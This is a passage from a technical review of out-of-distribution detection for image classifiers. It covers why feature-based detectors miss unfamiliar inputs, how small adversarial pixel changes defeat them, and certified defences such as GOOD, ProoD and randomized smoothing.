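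A *k*-NN detector with *k* = 1 and unscaled features closely resembles the ball detector, since it accepts any input whose nearest training example is close enough. The difference is that the builder calibrates its radius to accept, say, 95% of ID inputs, whereas the guarantee requires a radius no larger than τ. If the calibrated radius is larger than τ, or if nobody knows τ, the guarantee on misses no longer holds.

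Where the builder measures distance also matters. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may separate ID and OOD inputs in its features, but whether a particular network does so depends on what it was trained to distinguish. They also acknowledge that their results mostly don't explain why detectors work in practice, and suggest studying average cases instead of the worst case.

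### Features that leave out the difference

Li and colleagues argue that nothing in an ordinary classifier's training encourages this separation. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

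Dogs and cats look different to people, so the overlap comes from the network, which was never trained to tell them apart. The earlier example of the wolf among the dogs has the same problem, and a better score computed from the same features could do little to fix it.

To estimate how much this matters on ImageNet, Li and colleagues split the detection error into parts, using two tests that need OOD data:

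1. They trained a linear classifier, the *oracle*, to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images, and measured its AUROC on held-out images. They attribute whatever the oracle cannot separate to *indistinguishable features*.
2. They searched for a small set of feature directions that worked best for Mahalanobis distance on the same OOD images, keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them. They attribute the improvement over the full distance to *irrelevant features*, directions that add noise to the distance without helping to separate the two groups.

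In an invented example, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 75%, the version with the best directions 87%, and the oracle 92%. Of the 25 points between Mahalanobis distance and a perfect AUROC, irrelevant features then account for 12, indistinguishable features for 8, and other causes for 5.

Using only the best directions improved Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, and for two vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions differed between OOD sets. The 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from classes outside ImageNet-1K, made the detector worse on textures and nature photographs. A builder without OOD examples therefore cannot tell which directions to ignore.

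Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for every feature-based method. A linear oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images. The oracle also uses only the last features, and earlier layers may contain useful information that those features have lost. The test is still useful for diagnosis, because poor oracle performance suggests that changing the score alone may not help much.

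Two later studies applied similar tests to other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) examined five tasks in which models predict properties of materials. In three of them, even a classifier trained on labeled ID and OOD features had an AUROC of about 50%, so the features apparently contained no information that a better score could use. In the other two, the trained classifier reached 60%, about eight points above the average detector, so a better score might help there, but not by much.

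*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues and describes the two sets of findings as complementary. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it. The gap varied widely. With memos as the OOD class in a document dataset, Mahalanobis distance reached 93.7% and the trained classifier 98.5%, so "not detectable" is not a fair description of the memos. It is a fair description of newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where every detector scored between 51% and 60% while the trained classifier reached 88.2%.

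Balachandran also found that some apparent detector failures come from mistakes in the test. In an earlier version of the memo test, the detector's AUROC was only 32.6% because the model had been trained on memos, so they weren't OOD. After the model was retrained without memos, the same detector reached 91.1%. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair. Mistakes of this kind therefore probably don't explain the weak near-OOD results on the usual benchmarks.

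### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Another problem, according to Li and colleagues, is that softmax and other logit-based scores mostly reflect how sure the classifier is about *which* known class an input belongs to. An input can be ambiguous between known classes without being unfamiliar. For example, many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a dog next to a cat. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the ID data, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60% against ImageNet-OOD.

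Detectors also often miss OOD images. ImageNet classifiers were about as confident on images of striped patterns as on ordinary ID images, so detection was close to chance. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, softmax missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the 95% threshold.

Li and colleagues report similar failures in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Logit-based scores missed about 95% of the examples in one OOD dataset, SNLI, and over 80% in another, QNLI. The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it seems, because accepting those inputs may be correct. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data but takes its sentences from image captions, so it is covariate shift under the definition used here.

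Some researchers instead try to measure *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the model itself. One way is to train several networks and flag inputs on which they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the ID training set grows, even though the number of unfamiliar things in the world stays the same. When they trained a Bayesian last layer on airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added ID data.

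### Modeling the familiar data directly

A generative model estimates *p*(*x*), the probability density of the ID data, without using class labels. The ideal score for detecting OOD inputs depends on their density as well as on *p*(*x*), so flagging inputs only because *p*(*x*) is low can be suboptimal.

In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD inputs with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID density gives −2 and 2 the same score because they are equally far from 0. Yet an input near −2 is almost certainly ID, while one near 2 is probably OOD if the two kinds are equally common. Scoring inputs by the perfect density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Giving lower numbers higher scores reaches 92.1%, the best possible, even though that score describes the ID data badly.

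Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. They fitted normal distributions to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance step by step with one that has equal variance in every direction. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. A diffusion model did reasonably well on nature photographs but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

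Generative detectors can still work well in practice. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested several detectors on altered recordings of brain activity. A generative method detected them well, while softmax barely separated them from ordinary recordings. The alterations often reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to chance, so catching them would have prevented many wrong predictions. The altered recordings still had correct labels, so the result concerns covariate shift and not new classes.

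### Adding the missing features

A post-hoc detector can ignore irrelevant feature directions or use earlier layers, but it cannot recover a difference between inputs that no layer of the network preserves. Retraining can make the network preserve that difference if something in the training encourages this. Outlier exposure does so only for differences that separate the chosen outliers from in-distribution data.

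Broad pretraining is the best answer so far to the problem of anticipating outliers, because it can teach the network distinctions that the final task doesn't need. Li and colleagues agree that it generally helps. The largest of the twelve models in their scaling test, the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, still lost more than five points of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD because of indistinguishable features. That is a fairly small loss for a near-OOD test, and existing scores did not come close to the limit set by those features. The best of four logit-based scores missed 45% of the ImageNet-OOD images, so this model has more to gain from better scores than the small classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks.

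Some of the benefit may come from pretraining data that included the "unfamiliar" classes, as with other pretrained models. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD than other models with similar accuracy, but ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K.

The other part of the defense is that the best post-hoc scores have a far-OOD AUROC of about 97% on the standard ImageNet benchmark. A score can therefore measure something other than unfamiliarity and still rank most inputs correctly. Li and colleagues show that such a score has no guarantee, but it can perform well on average on benchmark inputs.

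But far-OOD success seems to depend on varied training data. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as medical scans or satellite pictures. A classifier trained on medical images missed 53% of handwritten digits at the 95% threshold, although digits look nothing like scans. They attribute this to the fact that every training image is a scan, so recognizing something as a scan never helps identify the disease. They prove that the most compressed features that still predict the labels contain no information about the domain.

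Real training doesn't compress features that far, so the theorem describes an extreme case. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) later examined the feature directions that ordinary training had suppressed on eight single-domain datasets. In 38 of 40 tests, OOD images still had more activity in those directions than ID images did. Standard distances and logits gave this difference little weight.

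Their remedy is a training-time method that needs no example outliers. It uses a frozen DINOv2 network as a teacher and removes from the teacher's features the directions that separate the known classes. The classifier learns to predict both the class labels and what remains of those features. The detector does not need the teacher after training, so it runs no slower. On ResNet-50, the method cut *k*-NN's miss rate on far-OOD images by an average of 12.9 percentage points without lowering classification accuracy. Training can therefore add useful features without a specific outlier set, although the teacher's own broad training data partly substitutes for one.

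Replacing the classifier's features entirely with pretrained ones detects images from other domains well but does not reliably detect new classes within the same domain. In the 2025 study, Yang and colleagues used *k*-NN distance on DINOv2 features without fine-tuning. This method missed only 0.9% of images from other domains (a digit rather than a scan, for example) but 79.7% of images from new classes within the same domain (such as a different disease).

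Training without labels does not always solve this problem either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail when the unlabeled training task is independent of the labels that define the ID classes. For example, if a network learns only to recognize the backgrounds of photographs, and every animal appears equally often in front of every background, the network's features cannot be used to detect a new animal.

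Yang and colleagues therefore use two detectors in sequence. The first flags images far from the training set in DINOv2's features, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. The second uses the classifier's features to look for new classes among the remaining images. This largely fixes the failure on handwritten digits, but detecting new diseases still depends on the second detector. In the same study, an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50 missed 61.8% of new classes within the domain.

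## Guarantees against deliberately altered inputs

The miss rates so far come from unaltered images. An attacker can get an OOD image past a detector by changing its pixels slightly, so that a person still sees a teapot but the detector gives the image a high score. Researchers usually limit the size of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is 0.01 per value, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which is hardly visible. A small CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so even this limit allows about 10²¹⁴⁷ altered versions, too many to test.

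Small changes matter because a network adds up many of them. Suppose a score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. Random noise of 0.01 per value would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.06. Changes of the same size, each chosen to raise the score, would raise it by 3.1.

### Detectors under attack

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on photographs of house numbers, using the highest softmax probability as the score. When they altered the house numbers within the 0.01 limit, AUROC fell from 93.8% to 0.3% for an ordinary classifier and from 97.3% to 0.0% for one trained with outlier exposure. Both results are far worse than chance, because nearly every altered house number got a higher score than nearly every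 real CIFAR-10 image.

Outlier exposure lowers the network's confidence on the training outliers, but it doesn't control confidence on slightly altered versions of them. Post-hoc scores can also fail badly. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports AUROCs of about 0.2% under attack for SCALE, ASH and two other scores on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Under a simpler attack, the same four scores had AUROCs of 66% to 74%, so a good result may only mean that the attack was weak.

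Some defenses have proved much weaker than their first tests suggested. ACET and ATOM both train the classifier on altered outliers, and the paper that introduced ATOM reported near-perfect detection under attack for both. Meinke and colleagues tested the published models with better-adapted attacks, allowing alterations only a third as large as those allowed in training. With house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC of ATOM's CIFAR-10 model fell to 8.6%. ACET's AUROC was 87.6% for CIFAR-10 but 0.0% for CIFAR-100.

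An attacker can also alter ID images to cause false alarms. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) altered both ID and OOD images by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Every existing detector in their main comparison fell below 50%, including those designed to resist attacks. Their defense, ATD, reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 55.3% on CIFAR-100. Neither ATD nor the later method in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) has a proven guarantee, so a stronger attack could still lower their results.

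Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found that a defense's performance depends on what the attack targets. One earlier defense had an AUROC of 81.3% when they attacked only the classifier, but 54.4% when they attacked the detector.

TriScore, the 2026 detector that combines three signals, shows the same weakness. Gursoy and Mansard first tested it with ten attacks that altered ID images to fool only the classifier. They counted the altered images as OOD, although a person would still put them in their original classes. TriScore had the highest average AUROC of the 16 detectors on each of four ImageNet networks, between 62% and 72%. They then tested an attacker who targeted both the classifier and TriScore. With a threshold that flags 5% of ID images, 86% to 99% of the altered images were both misclassified and accepted as ID. On the Swin-T transformer, the share was 16% when the attacker ignored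 the detector. Gursoy and Mansard therefore claim robustness only against attackers who do not target TriScore.

### Growing confidence far from the data

Even without an attacker, networks can be overconfident on inputs very far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this almost always happens in networks built from rectifiers (ReLUs).

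A rectifier passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no rectifier in the network switches between these two behaviors, each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The rectifiers have only finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides all inputs into finitely many regions, each with one such formula per logit. If an input is multiplied by a number β that keeps growing, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and every logit then changes at a constant rate as β grows.

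Suppose those rates are 0.2 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for horse, and ignore the constants. At β = 10, the logits are 2, 3 and 1, and the probability of "dog" is 67%. At β = 100, the logits are 20, 30 and 10, and the probability of "dog" is 99.995%, although the input may look nothing like a dog.

Retraining changes the rates, but the confidence still approaches 100% unless the highest rates are exactly tied. Outlier exposure therefore cannot guarantee low confidence everywhere. When Meinke and colleagues moved away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions, even networks with low confidence on the original images reached almost 100%. A guarantee requires a change to the architecture. CCU, an earlier method, adds density models of the ID data and the outliers to the classifier's output, which makes the class probabilities approach equality far from the training data.

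This problem is less serious for images because pixel values are bounded, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded. The theorem matters more for inputs without a fixed range, such as some sensor readings.

### Carrying bounds through the layers

A *certificate* is a proven upper limit on the score of every altered version of an image. One method, *interval bound propagation*, computes this limit by replacing each number in the network with its lowest and highest possible values.

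Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.3, and each may change by 0.01. Their ranges are 0.49 to 0.51 and 0.29 to 0.31. The first unit in the next layer computes 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.1, which is 0.20 for the original pixels. For the upper bound, take the highest value wherever the weight is positive and the lowest wherever it is negative:

2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.29 + 0.1 = 0.25

The opposite choices give a lower bound of 0.15. A rectifier then replaces any negative bound with zero, and the calculation continues with the next layer. The full calculation takes only about twice as much computation as running the network normally.

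The bounds are always valid, but they can be loose. Suppose a second unit computes −2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 0.5, which has a range of 0.35 to 0.45. The two units always add to 0.6 because the pixel terms cancel. Interval bound propagation treats the two ranges as independent, so it gives a range of 0.50 to 0.70 for the sum. The excess width grows with each layer, and in a deep network the bounds usually become too wide to be useful. The method works best with fairly shallow networks trained to keep the bounds tight.

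### Training the whole classifier on its bounds

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used these bounds in a training method called GOOD. For an outlier, GOOD computes the largest lead *u*ₖₗ that the logit of class *k* could have over that of class *l* in any altered version. The probability of class *k* then cannot exceed

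1 / (sum over all classes *l* of exp(−*u*ₖₗ))

with *u*ₖₖ = 0. If there are ten classes and no logit can lead another by more than 1, no class can get a probability above 1/(1 + 9*e*⁻¹), or 23%. GOOD adds a term to the usual classification loss that penalizes the largest possible lead, so training lowers the confidence on each outlier and on everything within the limit around it.

The outlier set for CIFAR-10 still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Training on these lowers the network's confidence on ID images, as it does in plain outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained a version, GOOD₈₀, that applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds. For the other 20%, it computes the same loss on the unaltered images.

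The *guaranteed AUROC* is the AUROC when every OOD image gets the highest score that its bounds allow. With CIFAR-100 images as OOD, applying the worst-case loss to all outliers gave a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2%, but an AUROC of only 70.0% on unaltered images. GOOD₈₀ had a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% and an AUROC of 85.6% on unaltered images.

The guarantees were much stronger when the OOD images were very different from the ID ones. For a house-number classifier, GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of at least 97% on three sets of natural images, with alterations limited to 0.03. For a handwritten-digit classifier, with a limit of 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC on letters was 3.3%, although the AUROC on unaltered letters was 99.0%.

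GOOD₈₀'s accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1%, the same as that of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. The worst-case loss therefore reduced accuracy little there, but the architecture that the bounds require is about five points less accurate than a standard ResNet-18. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with a different outlier set, its accuracy was about 87%. They could not get its accuracy above 25% on CIFAR-100.

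### A separate certified discriminator

ProoD, the method that Meinke and colleagues proposed instead, leaves classification to an ordinary network. A second, much smaller network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability *p* that an input is ID. If the classifier gives class *y* a probability of *q*ᵧ, and there are *K* classes, the combined probability is

*P*(*y*) = *p* · *q*ᵧ + (1 − *p*) / *K*

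The combined prediction is nearly the classifier's own when *p* is close to one, and gives every class a probability of about 1/*K* when *p* is close to zero. The second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't change which class is most likely. The score is the highest combined probability.

An attacker may be able to push *q*ᵧ all the way to 1, but no further. Substituting 1 for *q*ᵧ gives

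*P*(*y*) ≤ *p* + (1 − *p*) / *K* = 1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*) · *p*

This limit increases with *p*, so an upper bound on *p* gives an upper bound on the confidence. If there are ten classes and interval bound propagation shows that *p* cannot exceed 0.2 for any altered version, the confidence cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The proof requires bounds only for the discriminator, which has five layers and a single output, so the classifier can be any depth.

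Training has three stages:

1. Train the discriminator to give ID images a high *p* and outliers a low one. For outliers, the loss uses the upper bound on *p* over all alterations within the limit.
2. Add a constant Δ to the discriminator's output before it becomes a probability. The first stage treats ID images and worst-case outliers as equally common, which makes *p* too low for many ID images. A Δ of 3 multiplies the odds of "ID" by about 20.
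3. Freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure, applying the loss to the combined probabilities.

The builder chooses Δ by testing several values on outliers. Training Δ along with the classifier would make it very large, because a larger Δ raises the confidence on ID images, and the guarantee would disappear.

ProoD also keeps confidence from growing far from the data. The weights in the discriminator's last layer are all negative and multiply activations that cannot be negative. If at least one of those activations keeps growing as the input moves away, the discriminator's output falls without limit, *p* approaches zero and the predicted probability of every class approaches 1/*K*. This does not hold in directions where none of the activations keeps growing, but Meinke and colleagues found no such direction in 100 attempts.

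These are the results for CIFAR-10 classifiers with house numbers as the OOD images and a limit of 0.01:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, strongest attack found | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ATOM, retrained | 93.63% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD₈₀, retrained | 87.39% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
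| ProoD | 94.99% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For ProoD, these differ by less than a point, so a stronger attack could barely lower the one or a better proof raise the other. For GOOD₈₀, the gap is 33 points, and nobody knows where in that range the worst case lies.

Meinke and colleagues also tested ProoD on Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs of nine types of animal. The guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% for flowers, 65.7% for cars and 67.4% for aircraft. Flowers are harder partly because many of the ID photographs show insects on flowers. Accuracy was 97.25%, slightly higher than with outlier exposure alone.

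### How much the guarantee is worth

ProoD guarantees an AUROC of 53.3%, which is barely better than random guessing. Its advantage is combining this guarantee with normal accuracy and excellent detection of unaltered images. On harder problems the guaranteed AUROC falls below 50%. It was 46.1% for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as OOD, and between 9.0% and 22.5% for a CIFAR-100 classifier on four OOD sets.

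The guarantee is even less useful at a fixed threshold. ProoD's guaranteed upper limit on FPR95 was between 99.9% and 100% on every OOD set in the main tests. Actual attacks got at least 98.7% of the images accepted, so these limits are close to the true worst case.

The constant Δ probably explains much of this. If the bound on *p* is 0.2, a Δ of 3 raises it to 0.83, and the limit on confidence rises from 28% to 85%. The least confident ID images determine the threshold, which may well be below 85%. The discriminator does better on its own. On the flowers, cars and aircraft, it provably missed no more than 64% to 68% of altered images. A team could run it as a second detector with its own threshold and be sure of catching about a third of them, with up to 5% more false alarms.

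All these guarantees cover only tiny changes in pixel values, not rotations, added stickers or brightness changes above the limit. At the more common limit of 8/255, the 46.1% guarantee on CIFAR-100 images fell to 39.2%.

A certificate that similar images get similar scores also doesn't help if the detector already accepts the unaltered OOD image, for example by mistaking a wolf for a dog. ProoD, like outlier exposure, therefore depends on a suitable outlier set. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the guaranteed AUROC on house numbers was 19.7% with one outlier set and 33.9% with another. These guarantees, like any test result, hold only for the OOD sets tested.

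### Certifying a finished classifier

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier without retraining it. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and averages the results. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the average can change only slightly. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the method works with any classifier because the certificate depends only on the averaged probability and the permitted changes.

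If the average confidence is *p* and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then within a distance *r* of the image it cannot exceed

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *r*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.2, σ = 0.25 and *r* = 0.125, the limit is 37%. Here *r* is the ordinary straight-line distance over all the pixel values. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.55, for which the limit is 92%. Smoothing is therefore better suited to attacks that change a few pixels a little than to those that change every pixel.

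*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applies this idea to OOD detection and gives an upper limit on the confidence of any classifier, with no special training. The system has to process many noisy copies of every image, and the guarantee holds for the averaged predictions, which may be less accurate than the original ones. Because the average is estimated from a limited number of copies, the certificate uses confidence bounds on the average, which leave a small, chosen chance of error, as *Position* (2025) describes.

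Another approach is to build a network whose score cannot change by more than the distance the input moves. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) shows that the guaranteed AUROC can then be calculated from the scores alone. If the detector in the opening example, with its five ID and five OOD photographs, had this property, an attacker who moved every photograph by a distance of 0.05 could lower each ID score and raise each OOD score by at most 0.05. Recounting the 25 pairs with these worst-case scores gives a guaranteed AUROC of 80%, compared with 86% without an attack. This is a training-time method because an ordinary network doesn't have the property.

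ProoD falls between the two approaches. Its bound holds for any classifier, so a team can train the discriminator separately and attach it to a finished model without changing any predicted label. Meinke and colleagues did this with a classifier already trained with outlier exposure. On Restricted ImageNet, its AUROC on unaltered images stayed the same, and the guaranteed AUROC on the natural-image sets rose from zero to between 50.1% and 59.7%. Training the classifier together with the frozen discriminator added another seven or eight points.

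The discriminator for the CIFAR models is only 11 MB, but it took about 16 hours to train on one GPU, compared with a little over four for the classifier. On Restricted ImageNet it took 44 hours. Adding the discriminator to a finished classifier preserves the classifier's accuracy, but a team still has to train the discriminator and collect outliers, which post-hoc detectors usually don't require.
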